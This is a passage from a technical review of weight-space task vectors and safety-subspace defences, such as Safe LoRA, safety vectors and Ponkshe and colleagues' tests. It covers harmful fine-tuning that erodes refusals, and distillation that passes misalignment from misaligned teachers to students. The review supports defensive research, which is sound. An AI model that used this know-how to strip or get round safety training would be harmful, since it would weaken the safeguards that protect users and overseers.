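The one-sided PPO vectors have a cosine of nearly 0.9 across seeds, but their differences have a cosine of only 0.2. This can happen when every run makes the same large change, because subtraction removes it. Suppose that with one seed, training towards harmlessness changes two weights by (10, 2) and training towards harm changes them by (10, −1), so the difference is (0, 3). With another seed, the changes are (10, 0) and (10, 1), so the difference is (0, −1). The two runs towards harmlessness have a cosine of 0.98 because they share the change of 10, and so do the two runs towards harm, but the differences point in opposite directions.

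The published cosines give an estimate of how large this shared part was. Write the two one-sided vectors from a seed as

τ₊ = c + d + n₊ and τ₋ = c − d + n₋,

where c is the shared drift, which both runs undergo whichever way the preference points, d is the contrast between them, and n₊ and n₋ are noise. Assume that c and d are the same for every seed and orthogonal to each other. Assume also that the noise is independent in every run, has the same typical size throughout, and is orthogonal to c and d. If C, D and N are the squared lengths of c, d and the noise, the expected cosines between two seeds are

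one-sided vectors: (C + D) / (C + D + N)

differences: 4D / (4D + 2N).

The second formula follows because the difference is 2d + n₊ − n₋. Subtraction cancels c, but it doesn't cancel independent noise.

For harmlessness, the one-sided cosines of 0.896 and 0.877 average about 0.887, which gives C + D ≈ 7.8N. The difference's cosine of 0.208 gives D ≈ 0.13N, so C is about 7.7N. The shared drift therefore has about 60 times the squared length of the contrast, or nearly eight times its length. The same calculation for helpfulness gives a squared-length ratio of about 50.

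On these assumptions, the contrast makes up only about 1.5% of the squared length of a one-sided PPO vector. The vector's stability across seeds would therefore mostly reflect the drift, and would be weak evidence for calling the vector "harmlessness". Subtraction removes the drift, but about 79% of the squared length of what remains is noise from the particular seed. Averaging would reduce this noise, but two such averages would each need about 34 pairs of runs to reach a cosine of 0.9 with each other.

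The result depends most on the assumption of independent noise. If runs with the same seed shared some of their noise, subtraction would cancel the shared part, and the true ratio of drift to contrast would be higher than 60. If the noise in the two runs were exactly opposite, the ratio would fall to about 29. These figures are rough because three seeds provide only three pairs, but the drift is much larger than the contrast in either case. If the calculation is right, the weight changes from a PPO run towards harmlessness and one towards harm should have a cosine of about 0.86, which is easy to test.

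Behaviour might be stable across seeds even when the vector is not, because much of the variation in the vector might have little effect on the model's output. Liang and colleagues report results from single runs unless they specify otherwise, so the refusal score of 0.698 could be typical of PPO vectors or particular to one seed. Measuring refusals separately for each seed would show which.

### Why opposing DPO vectors are not exact opposites

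The shared drift was much smaller with DPO. The loss for one pair of answers is −log σ(βm), where σ maps any number to a probability, β is a constant, and m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Swapping the labels turns m into −m. Both runs start with m at zero, so their first gradients are exact opposites. If the model stayed in its linear range and nothing else acted on the weights, the two task vectors would have a cosine of −1.

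The cosines that Liang and colleagues measured ranged from −0.47 in Mistral-7B to −0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B. The runs must therefore have developed a shared component during training. One likely reason is that the gradients stop mirroring each other once the two models have moved apart. Another is weight decay, which slightly shrinks all weights in both runs. Longer training would give both effects more time to accumulate, so the length of a run can affect how much of its vector is contrast.

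Noise is negligible in the DPO vectors, so the same decomposition gives a cosine of (D − C)/(C + D) between opposing vectors. A cosine of −0.71 means that the drift has about 0.17 times the squared length of the contrast, and −0.47 means about 0.36 times. The estimate for PPO was 60 times.

Liang and colleagues take the incomplete opposition between the two sides as a sign that each holds distinct information. Using both sides beat using the positive side alone in all six comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. In Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness rose only from 1.370 to 1.385, while harmlessness rose from 1.968 to 3.585. But subtracting the negative side lengthens the step and removes the shared drift, and either change could produce the gains even if the negative run contributed nothing distinct about the preference.

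### The same solutions under different losses

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) controlled the data more tightly. They used a stronger model to generate four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and marked each solution right or wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these solutions with each of six losses, starting every run from the same random LoRA matrices. They later added an online method in which the model wrote its own solutions.

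GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

| Training method | Cosine with the SFT vector |
|---|---|
| Imitate only the correct solutions | 0.977 |
| Imitate all solutions, weighted by correctness | 0.967 |
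| GRPO on the fixed solutions | about 0.74 |
| SFT with each token's loss multiplied by the model's probability for it | 0.572 |
| DPO on right and wrong solutions | about 0.06 |
| GRPO on the model's own solutions | 0.025 |

Leaving out every wrong solution hardly changed the SFT vector, so the vector probably has more to do with writing like the stronger model than with correctness, although the result also depends on how many of the solutions were wrong. Changing how much each token counted had a far larger effect, even though it used no information about correctness.

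Some of the differences have causes other than the loss. DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller than the other methods did, and it trained on about 1,800 pairs of solutions, while they trained on about 75,000 single examples. Nikolich and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by a factor of ten, with the same loss, reduced the cosine to about 0.55, while the length of the vector changed only about threefold. For comparison, *PRISM* (2026) reports cosines of 0.52 and 0.62 between weight changes from two different data mixtures in two other models. Changing the learning rate can therefore change a vector's direction about as much as changing the data can, and rescaling the vector afterwards will not restore its direction.

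GRPO differs from SFT partly because it subtracts the average score from each solution's score. Suppose two of four solutions are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0. Subtracting the average gives them weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 in the update. If each solution's gradient is a common part μ plus a part specific to that solution, μ cancels because the weights add up to zero. SFT gives every solution a positive weight, so μ remains.

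*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) extends this argument to different tasks. If the tasks share a dominant direction μ, their SFT gradients must have a positive cosine, while their GRPO gradients overlap only through the parts specific to each task. Two SFT vectors may therefore look related because both models learned to imitate text, whatever the concepts were. The imitation loss in Liang and colleagues' PPO runs could have caused the drift those runs shared in the same way.

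The version of GRPO that Nikolich and colleagues applied to fixed solutions adds 0.1 to every weight, so the weights no longer add up to zero and some of μ remains. This may partly explain why its vector stayed fairly close to the SFT vector. Nikolich and colleagues attribute the difference between the two GRPO results to whether the model wrote its own solutions. But the online run also had a lower learning rate and fewer training steps, which could also explain the difference.

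Behavioural evidence also suggests that the objective has an effect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used three methods to train student models from misaligned teachers on harmless prompts. In SFT, the student imitated answers that the teacher had written. In off-policy distillation, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and the teacher scored only the tokens the student had chosen.

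Both kinds of distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT, even though students in the on-policy version never saw text from the teacher. Changing the data while keeping the teacher fixed changed the amount of misalignment, but the teacher determined which subjects and kinds of task the misalignment affected most.

### Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning

Developers often apply SFT first and then reinforcement learning, so a difference between the two resulting vectors may reflect the order as well as the objective. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared weight changes from published language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the part of each change that recombines the input and output directions already present in a pre-trained weight matrix.

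When reinforcement learning or DPO followed SFT, the typical cosine between the two stages' weight changes was below 0.008. Qi and colleagues tested the cosines against those of random changes to matrices of the same shape. The cosines were significantly negative in six of twelve cases, significantly positive in three, and indistinguishable from chance in three. The later stage sometimes partly reversed the SFT, but its weight changes were mostly in a new direction.

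The weight differences of models trained separately from the same starting point usually had cosines between 0.003 and 0.146, and every pair was above chance. The type of training did not predict how similar they were. Pairs of reinforcement learning runs ranged from 0.003 to 0.037, no higher than pairs that combined SFT with reinforcement learning.

One exception was a pair of Qwen3-14B models, one trained with SFT and the other with GRPO on controlled data and computation, whose directions had a cosine of 0.98. Qi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has almost no effect on the direction when data and computation match.

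Another possible explanation is that both models started from a slightly different checkpoint from the one that Qi and colleagues subtracted. Both vectors would then contain the difference between those checkpoints. The sizes of the changes suggest this. The GRPO run apparently changed the weights by 8.25% of their length, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% in four of the other five cases where reinforcement learning started from the base model. The SFT run changed them by 8.4%.

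Suppose this difference was 8.25% long, the GRPO run added almost nothing to it, and the SFT run added an orthogonal change of 1.6%. The SFT vector would have a length of √(8.25² + 1.6²) ≈ 8.4%, and its cosine with the GRPO vector would be 8.25/8.4 ≈ 0.98. Both figures match the reported ones, though this doesn't prove that the checkpoints differed. Subtracting one trained model from the other would avoid the problem, since any common starting point cancels.

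The exception also shows that models can perform very differently even when the cosine between their vectors is high. The SFT and GRPO vectors were nearly parallel, but the SFT model averaged 49.1% over five mathematics tests and the GRPO model averaged 66.5%.

The length of a weight change can be as misleading as its direction. In MiMo-7B, another open model, SFT changed the weights by 18.9% of their length and raised the average on the same tests from 9.6% to 65.6%. Reinforcement learning from the same base changed them by only 0.2%, yet raised the average to 49.7%. Ranking the two changes by length would greatly understate the effect of reinforcement learning.

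Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, found a similar imbalance when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with SFT and reinforcement learning on the same data. The SFT vector was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement learning vector. The two runs changed 44.91% of the weights in opposite directions. This is slightly less than the roughly 50% expected for two unrelated vectors, although they call it "severe sign interference".

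To reduce the interference, Yuan and colleagues kept only the largest tenth of the entries in each vector and set the rest to zero. Opposite signs then occurred in 7.1% of the remaining reinforcement learning entries. Most of that drop is automatic, because a zero has no sign to conflict with. If the positions of the largest entries were unrelated across vectors, one in ten would have overlapped and half of those would have had opposite signs, which gives 5%.

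### Subtracting an SFT model from a reinforcement-learned one

Such a difference in length creates a problem for vectors like the one in *Reasoning Vectors*, which subtracts a model trained with SFT from one trained with GRPO. If both runs start separately from the base model, the difference is

v = τ_RL − τ_SFT.

If τ_SFT is 30 times as long as τ_RL and the two are orthogonal, v has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with −τ_SFT. Adding v to a model is then almost the same as subtracting τ_SFT, and the name "reasoning vector" describes only a very small part of v.

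Subtracting an SFT vector can improve reasoning even when reinforcement learning contributes nothing to the gain. In experiments by Nikolich and colleagues, SFT lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K from 94.0% to 87.6%, while online GRPO left it at 93.7%. Subtracting the SFT model's weights from the GRPO model's would give a vector whose cosine similarity with the reversed SFT change is above 0.99. Adding that vector to the SFT model would restore most of the lost accuracy, although GRPO had not improved the model's score on this test.

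If the GRPO run instead starts from the SFT model, the SFT change cancels:

(θ0 + τ_SFT + τ_RL) − (θ0 + τ_SFT) = τ_RL.

*Reasoning Vectors* does not make clear whether its two models were trained separately or in sequence. It describes them as identically initialised, which suggests separate runs, but also describes the GRPO model as "further trained on the same data". *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) interprets the runs as separate and deliberately trains its own models in sequence. It calls the resulting difference a skill vector and reports that this vector is nearly orthogonal to the SFT change.

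Some of the reported gains also came from the prompt. The edited 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 4.9 points higher than the original on GSM8K and 12.3 points higher in logical deduction, but only the edited model was told to "Think step by step". The vector alone added 2.6 and 10.2 points. Subtracting it from the original model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 45.1% to 33.4%, so the vector had a substantial effect on mathematics. Subtracting the SFT vector by itself would show how much of that effect depended on GRPO.

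### LoRA and the meaning of a low cosine

A low cosine between two LoRA vectors may reflect their random starting points and nothing about what the models learned. Of the two thin matrices in LoRA's product BA, A selects directions in the input and B determines what the layer does with them. A usually starts with random values and B starts at zero. If an ordinary gradient step would change the full matrix by −ηG, where G is the gradient and η is the learning rate, the first LoRA step changes it by

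−ηG AᵀA.

The change can therefore respond only to input directions set by the random matrix A. With a rank of 16 and inputs of 4,096 dimensions, the weight changes from two runs with the same gradient but different random matrices would have an expected cosine of about 16/4,096, or 0.004, after this step.

In the two-feature model, suppose A stays close to its starting values, as it does early in training, and happens to select only the harm feature in one run and only the list feature in another. Training on harmful lists would then produce the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, yet both models score every training example correctly. They would disagree completely about harmful prose, so we can't tell from the low cosine whether the models will behave alike on new inputs.

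Nikolich and colleagues found this sensitivity in practice. SFT vectors from two seeds had a cosine of 0.07 at their lowest learning rate and 0.36 at their highest, where A presumably could move further from its starting values. The main output directions agreed at 0.99 across seeds, but the main input directions agreed at only 0.07. The loss stayed flat along the line between the two models, and Nikolich and colleagues call them the same solution. That is plausible for mathematics, but models that rely on different shortcuts can also have a flat loss between them.

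The seed also affects the comparison between losses. With the same seed, vectors from SFT and from imitating only correct solutions had a cosine of 0.996, much higher than the agreement between two SFT runs with different seeds. Sharing the initial matrices made it possible to see the effect of the loss, but it also made the vectors look more alike than vectors from independent runs would.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, found cosines near zero between independently trained LoRA updates for GSM8K and SVAMP, two similar sets of math word problems. They interpret this as separate runs reaching different, unaligned solutions. But if the runs started from different random matrices, cosines near zero would be unsurprising even for two runs on the same dataset.

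The updates were then trained jointly, with a penalty that pushed them in the same direction. As the penalty grew, the updates became more aligned, while average accuracy in mathematics and coding stayed stable. Models can therefore reach similar accuracy with weight changes that point in very different directions. The comparison measured only accuracy, so the aligned and unaligned models might still make different mistakes.

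Weight changes of similar size can also have different effects. *PRISM* applied reinforcement learning to base models and to versions that had already received intermediate training on selected data. The weight changes were nearly identical in size and distribution across the model, but the models with intermediate training improved much more.

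## Whether safety directions are separate from general learning

Fine-tuning a chat model often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. If safety had its own direction in weight space, a developer could add that direction back afterwards, or prevent new training from changing the weights along it. Several defences use this idea, with large reported gains in safety and little reported loss of ability. Their experiments mostly compare one defence with another, which doesn't show that the direction is specific to safety. The most thorough test of that claim found no separate safety subspace, although its results are weaker evidence against one than its conclusion suggests.

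### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets, covering programming, mathematics and instructions in three languages. The original model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of their 550 test questions. After fine-tuning, the average was 22.2% when they updated all the weights and 33.6% when they used LoRA.

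Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the pre-trained model it came from contains helpfulness as well as safety. They therefore made their safety vector by training a copy of the chat model to answer 100 harmful questions and subtracting the copy's weights from the chat model's. Adding half of this vector to the fine-tuned models lowered the share of harmful answers to 4.7% with full fine-tuning and 13.2% with LoRA, with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. In the LoRA models, accuracy fell from 15.9% to 14.6% in programming and stayed at 26.4% in mathematics.

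The 100 questions came from the same set of 550, but the vector also worked on a separate set, HarmfulQA, where it cut the LoRA models' share of harmful answers from 18.2% to 5.9%. The main comparison was with DARE, a method that sets random entries of the fine-tuning update to zero and enlarges the rest. DARE alone hardly changed the results, so randomly removing entries doesn't explain the vector's effect. But the vector still has the usual confounds of a harmful dataset, including the habit of answering. A copy trained on 100 harmless questions with similar answers would be a better control.

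Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, made a harm vector by training on harmful answers and subtracted it from several models. They compared the whole vector with a version that kept only the largest 10% of its entries. In Llama-2 and Mistral chat models, subtracting the whole vector made attacks slightly more successful in nine of ten tests, while subtracting the trimmed vector made them less successful in all ten. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the success rate against Llama-2 was 19.8% before subtraction, 21.7% after subtracting the whole vector, and 12.9% after subtracting the trimmed one.

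In a model fine-tuned for mathematics, however, the whole vector worked as well as the trimmed one, lowering the rate from 79.6% to 50.8%. Subtracting a vector that represented harm should not make chat models more harmful, as subtracting the whole vector did. This is easier to explain if the whole vector contains other changes whose effects depend on the model. Hazra and colleagues got their best results by also steering activations, which lowered the AdvBench rate for Llama-2 to 6.2% but also lowered its score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects, from 46.9% to 45.6%.

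### Projecting onto an alignment subspace

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the fine-tuning update itself. For each layer, they take the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

and use it to build the projection matrix

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

They replace the layer's LoRA update ΔW with ĈΔW if the two point in sufficiently different directions. This is meant to keep only the part of the update that lies in the subspace V defines, which they take to represent safety.

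An attack that trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness from 1.058 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.31 to 4.54. Projecting every layer brought the scores to 1.055 and 6.34. These are almost exactly the original model's scores, so the projection may simply have undone the fine-tuning.

The mathematics makes this likely. If V is a square matrix of full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix, and an exact projection leaves the update unchanged. The default version of Safe LoRA uses a faster formula instead,

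C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This is not a projection. For example, if V is diagonal with entries 0.3 and 0.1, Ĉ changes nothing, but C multiplies the first output of the update by 0.28 and the second by 0.03. These factors always add up to ‖V‖. In a layer with 4,096 outputs and a ‖V‖ of 4, they would average about 0.001, so C would nearly delete a typical update.

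Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact formula, which brought the harmfulness score down to 1.18. If V had full rank and the calculation were accurate, the score would have stayed at 4.66. Either V had lower rank in practice or numerical error changed the result.

A more realistic test mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. Safe LoRA projected only seven layers, about 11% of the total. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summarisation score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. Two defences that add safety examples to the training data reached harmfulness scores of 1.32 and 1.48. Safe LoRA is therefore competitive without extra data, but testing whether the alignment direction matters would require comparing it with a random subspace, or with shrinking the same seven updates by the same amount. Computing V with an unaligned model made by harmful fine-tuning gave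 nearly the same results as using the pre-trained model, as one would expect if shrinkage caused most of the effect.

Safety scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and then gave them harmful requests. Some models answered with a single letter, and Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, marked many of these answers unsafe. A defence that shrank the fine-tuning update would make these models answer in full sentences again, so the safety score could improve without the models becoming more cautious.

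### Later defences

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trained models for safety with LoRA and compared the directions of the update with the main directions of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that LoRA builds a nearly orthogonal safety subspace. But the low similarity could come from LoRA's random starting directions. In a layer 4,096 wide, the largest of a few hundred random cosines would be about 0.05. The paper also found that LoRA safety training changed the model's internal states on harmless inputs less than full fine-tuning did, which is better evidence for separation.

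In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into a part that matters for safety and a part that doesn't, and train only the second. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics this way, 3.6% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, an earlier defence that keeps updates close to the alignment direction. Mathematics accuracy was also higher, at 28.0% compared with 26.0%. Improving both at once should be difficult if safety and learning are inseparable. However, the comparison is between two defences, so AsFT may have blocked more learning than it needed to.

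### The tests by Ponkshe and colleagues

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, tested the assumption behind these defences in five models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They first used the alignment difference, which is the weights of the company's aligned version of each model minus those of the pre-trained version. Because alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, they repeated the tests with a second difference, from versions of the two Llama models that they had tuned for safety.

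For each layer, they applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size. Each part has one direction in the layer's inputs and one in its outputs. They collected the k largest output directions as the columns of a matrix U_k and formed the projection

P_k = U_kU_kᵀ.

A further fine-tuning update Δ then splits into P_kΔ, the part inside the alignment subspace, and Δ − P_kΔ, the part outside it. The energy retained by the projection is the share of squared length inside,

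E_k = ‖P_kΔ‖²/‖Δ‖².

If an update has length 5 and its projection has length 3, the retained energy is 9/25, or 0.36.

They used two random controls. For one, they picked k of the alignment difference's own output directions at random, regardless of size. For the other, they took the directions from a random matrix. These are better controls than the random vector in the 2022 toxicity experiment, because every version projects a real fine-tuning update and only the subspace is random.

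In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers from a dataset called BeaverTails. They then kept only the part of each update inside a subspace. Retained energy grew in proportion to k and was the same for the alignment directions and both controls, so neither kind of training was concentrated in the main alignment directions. But keeping those directions preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the increase in harm than keeping random ones did. They conclude that any training along these directions has large effects.

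The second experiment trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the update. In Llama-2 7B, the whole update raised accuracy on GSM8K from 20% to 30%, and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08 out of 5. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more directions, accuracy and harm fell together. Removing the largest alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but it did not reduce harm more. They also checked single layers in the smallest Qwen model and found none that separated accuracy from harm.

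The third experiment compared the updates directly. For each one, they took the fewest output directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain these directions for two updates, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²/min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. Two random subspaces in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so with 1,000 directions each out of 4,096, chance alone gives 0.24.

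Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. At the depths that Ponkshe and colleagues mainly report, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful updates. The alignment difference and the harmful update did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model, although a safety subspace should make them overlap strongly, because both change how safe the model is. With the safety-tuned models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and safety-tuning updates.

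In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, through the models and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations for every pair of datasets overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models the mathematics prompts overlapped with a harmful set more than the two harmful sets did with each other. Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal gave similar results.

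All the weight-space findings also held in a Llama-3.2 1B model that the researchers had tuned for safety with DPO. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores and refusals of harmless questions stayed almost constant across the projections, so neither general damage nor excessive refusal explains the results.

### The size of the gaps

The first experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the claim that these directions amplify helpful and harmful behaviour equally. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, with both scores where the two random controls differ.

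| Model | Maths, before and after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm, before and after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66, 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55, 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44, 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 21% | 16%, 17% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11, 3.05 |
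| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

On mathematics, the top directions beat the random ones by one point in two models and lost by one point in another. The test has about 1,300 questions, so gaps that small could easily be chance. On harm, the top directions had the larger effect in all five models.

Dividing each gap by the effect of the full update puts the two behaviours on a common scale. On average, the advantage of the top directions was 9% of the full effect for mathematics and 23% for harm. The comparison is rough, because neither score has to rise in proportion to the amount of update kept. In Llama-2 7B, matching the top quarter would take about 60% of the directions, chosen at random, for harm, but less than 40% for accuracy.

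The alignment directions therefore seem to matter somewhat more for harm than for mathematics. This is some evidence that they contain information about safety, although a direction that also helps with mathematics is not specific to safety. The difference was weak in the mixed training of the second experiment. The reported scores for keeping the top quarter show an advantage in harm of at most about 0.15 points, and none in either Llama model.

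The safety-tuned models are a weaker test than they appear. Tuning lowered the harm score from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama-3.2 1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama-2 7B, whereas Meta's aligned versions scored 2.80 and 1.74. A weight difference that made the models only slightly safer may not contain much of whatever makes an aligned model safe.

### What subspace overlap can miss

Two subspaces can overlap heavily even though each contains a direction that the other lacks. In three dimensions, the xy-plane and the xz-plane share only the x axis, so their overlap is 0.5, and the y axis belongs only to the first plane. If two 1,000-dimensional subspaces shared 999 dimensions, their overlap would be 0.999, but each would still contain one direction orthogonal to the other subspace. A high overlap therefore rules out separate subspaces, but it doesn't rule out a single vector that belongs to only one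 of them.

The measure also ignores inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one active on harmful requests and the other on mathematics problems. Harmful training strengthens the link from the first input to a certain output, and mathematics training strengthens the link from the second input to the same output. With one row per output, the updates are

| | Harmful-request input | Mathematics input |
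|---|---|---|
| Harmful training | 1 | 0 |
| Mathematics training | 0 | 1 |

for that output, and zero for all others. Both updates have the same single output direction, so their overlap is 1. Yet their cosine similarity as weight vectors is 0, and each affects only its own kind of request. Removing the shared output direction would erase both updates, and harm and mathematics would fall together, as in the second experiment. This pattern therefore can't show that the updates are inseparable. A projection on the input side would separate them completely.

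Real updates are unlikely to be this tidy, but the example fits evidence from individual weights. Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful output by zeroing at most 0.001% of a model's parameters, after excluding those that mattered for ordinary tasks. So few weights would be a negligible part of a subspace with hundreds of dimensions in every layer.

The activation experiment has a similar limitation, because it compares the directions in which activations are largest. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first number accounts for 99% of the energy in both sets, so their main subspaces are identical. But the sign of the second number always distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

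*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) assumes that a model packs many features into fewer dimensions, with only a few active at once. Under this assumption, it proves that searching for the safety subspace directly in the activations leaves an error that never disappears. The error can become arbitrarily small if the features are first separated with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. The proof doesn't show that real safety features are this easy to separate.

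Ponkshe and colleagues accept part of this. They say their results are compatible with directions that control refusal in a particular model, and that they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety. They also limit the study to linear subspaces, and the version published in 2026 has the more precise title *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

### Mathematics as the contrast

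Mathematics problems are very different from harmful requests, so if the same directions matter for both, that suggests they matter for learning in general. Mathematics is therefore useful for showing that a subspace is not specific to safety.

It is less suitable for identifying what the harmful update contains, because it doesn't control for the style of the BeaverTails answers or for willingness to answer. The aligned models presumably refused very few mathematics problems, so greater willingness to answer could explain why the alignment directions had a stronger effect on harm. Training on safe but useful answers to sensitive questions would help to separate willingness to answer from harmfulness.

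In the third experiment, mathematics and harmful training both began from the aligned model and used the same optimiser and learning rate, while the company's alignment training was a separate and much longer process. This shared setup would probably make the first two overlap more, whatever they taught. The setup can't explain the safety-tuned result, where mathematics overlapped most with safety tuning, so the general pattern does not depend entirely on it.

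The first experiment reports mathematics accuracy for the models trained on mathematics, and harm for the models trained on harmful answers. Measuring both behaviours in every model would test specificity more directly. Developers also need to know whether the part of a mathematics update inside the alignment subspace makes the model less safe. If it does, and the part outside doesn't, the subspace would be useful even though mathematics updates also lie partly inside it.

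### Whether different datasets find the same weights

If safety has its own place in the weights, different sets of harmful prompts should identify the same place. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four published methods, which look for safety in individual weights, neurons, LoRA updates or whole layers. They could not reproduce the results for layers. They ran each of the other three methods on ten datasets and measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights or neurons found every time by the number found at least once.

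The result ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 in most cases, though one LoRA case was only 0.01. It fell sharply after Li, Su and colleagues removed everything that also mattered for ordinary instructions, dropping from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They conclude that current methods do not reliably find a safety region that is independent of the dataset.

A ten-way comparison is very strict, however. Suppose ten regions of equal size share a common core, and the rest of each region is unique to one dataset. If the core is 80% of each region, the score is

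0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.29,

which is about what one of the methods scored on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the top 1% of weights. Random regions of that size would score almost zero. After removing the weights used for ordinary instructions, the score was 0.18, which is compatible with a core of up to 69%. The results therefore rule out a region that is identical for every dataset, but a substantial shared core remains possible.

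### Defences that need no safety direction

A defence can work even if safety has no separate direction. Deleting a fine-tuning update completely restores the original model's safety, whatever the update contains, and part of Safe LoRA's effect may come from removing the update in this way. A less drastic approach is to keep the model's behaviour fixed on harmful requests and let it change on other requests.

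*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by projecting on the input side. It collects a layer's inputs on harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X and requires each weight update to satisfy

ΔW X = 0.

The layer's output on those prompts is then the same before and after training. In practice, the condition holds only approximately, because the method confines the update to the input directions in which X varies least. The method also adds a constraint on activations.

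This argument doesn't require the protected directions to be specific to safety. In the example with two inputs, the method would block harmful training and allow mathematics training, even though both change the same output. The more the inputs overlap, the more the protection limits other learning. This limit could be substantial if ordinary requests use mostly the same input directions as harmful ones, as the activation experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues suggests. The method also protects only the directions that the prompts in X activate, so a harmful request that activates other directions can still get a different answer after training.

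## Weight differences compared with activation probes and steering

A weight change can affect what a model writes only by changing its activations, so it may be easier to look for a concept in the activations. The usual method is to take the difference between the model's average activations on examples with the concept and on examples without it. The resulting direction can be used as a probe or a steering vector. Activation directions take less compute to make than task vectors and are easier to check on individual inputs, but they have many of the same confounds.

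### What each method does to an activation

Let x be the activations entering a layer and W the layer's weight matrix, so that the layer computes Wx. A linear probe computes a score, the dot product v·x, and leaves the model unchanged. Steering adds a fixed vector u to the layer's output, which becomes Wx + u. A weight change ΔW gives

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx,

so what it adds depends on the input.

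The simplest weight change is a matrix of rank one, ΔW = uvᵀ, which adds

ΔWx = u(v·x).

The edit combines a probe with a steering vector. The reading direction v determines how strongly the edit responds to an input, and the writing direction u determines what it adds. Suppose x contains the two features from the earlier model, harm and list format, v is (0.5, 0.5), and u makes a refusal more likely.

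| Text | Probe score v·x | Weight change adds | Steering adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful list | 1 | u | u |
| Harmful prose | 0.5 | 0.5u | u |
| Harmless list | 0.5 | 0.5u | u |
| Harmless prose | 0 | nothing | u |

The weight change responds equally to harmful prose and harmless lists because its reading direction, v, confounds harmfulness with list formatting. Steering does not use v, but it also makes refusals more likely for harmless prose.

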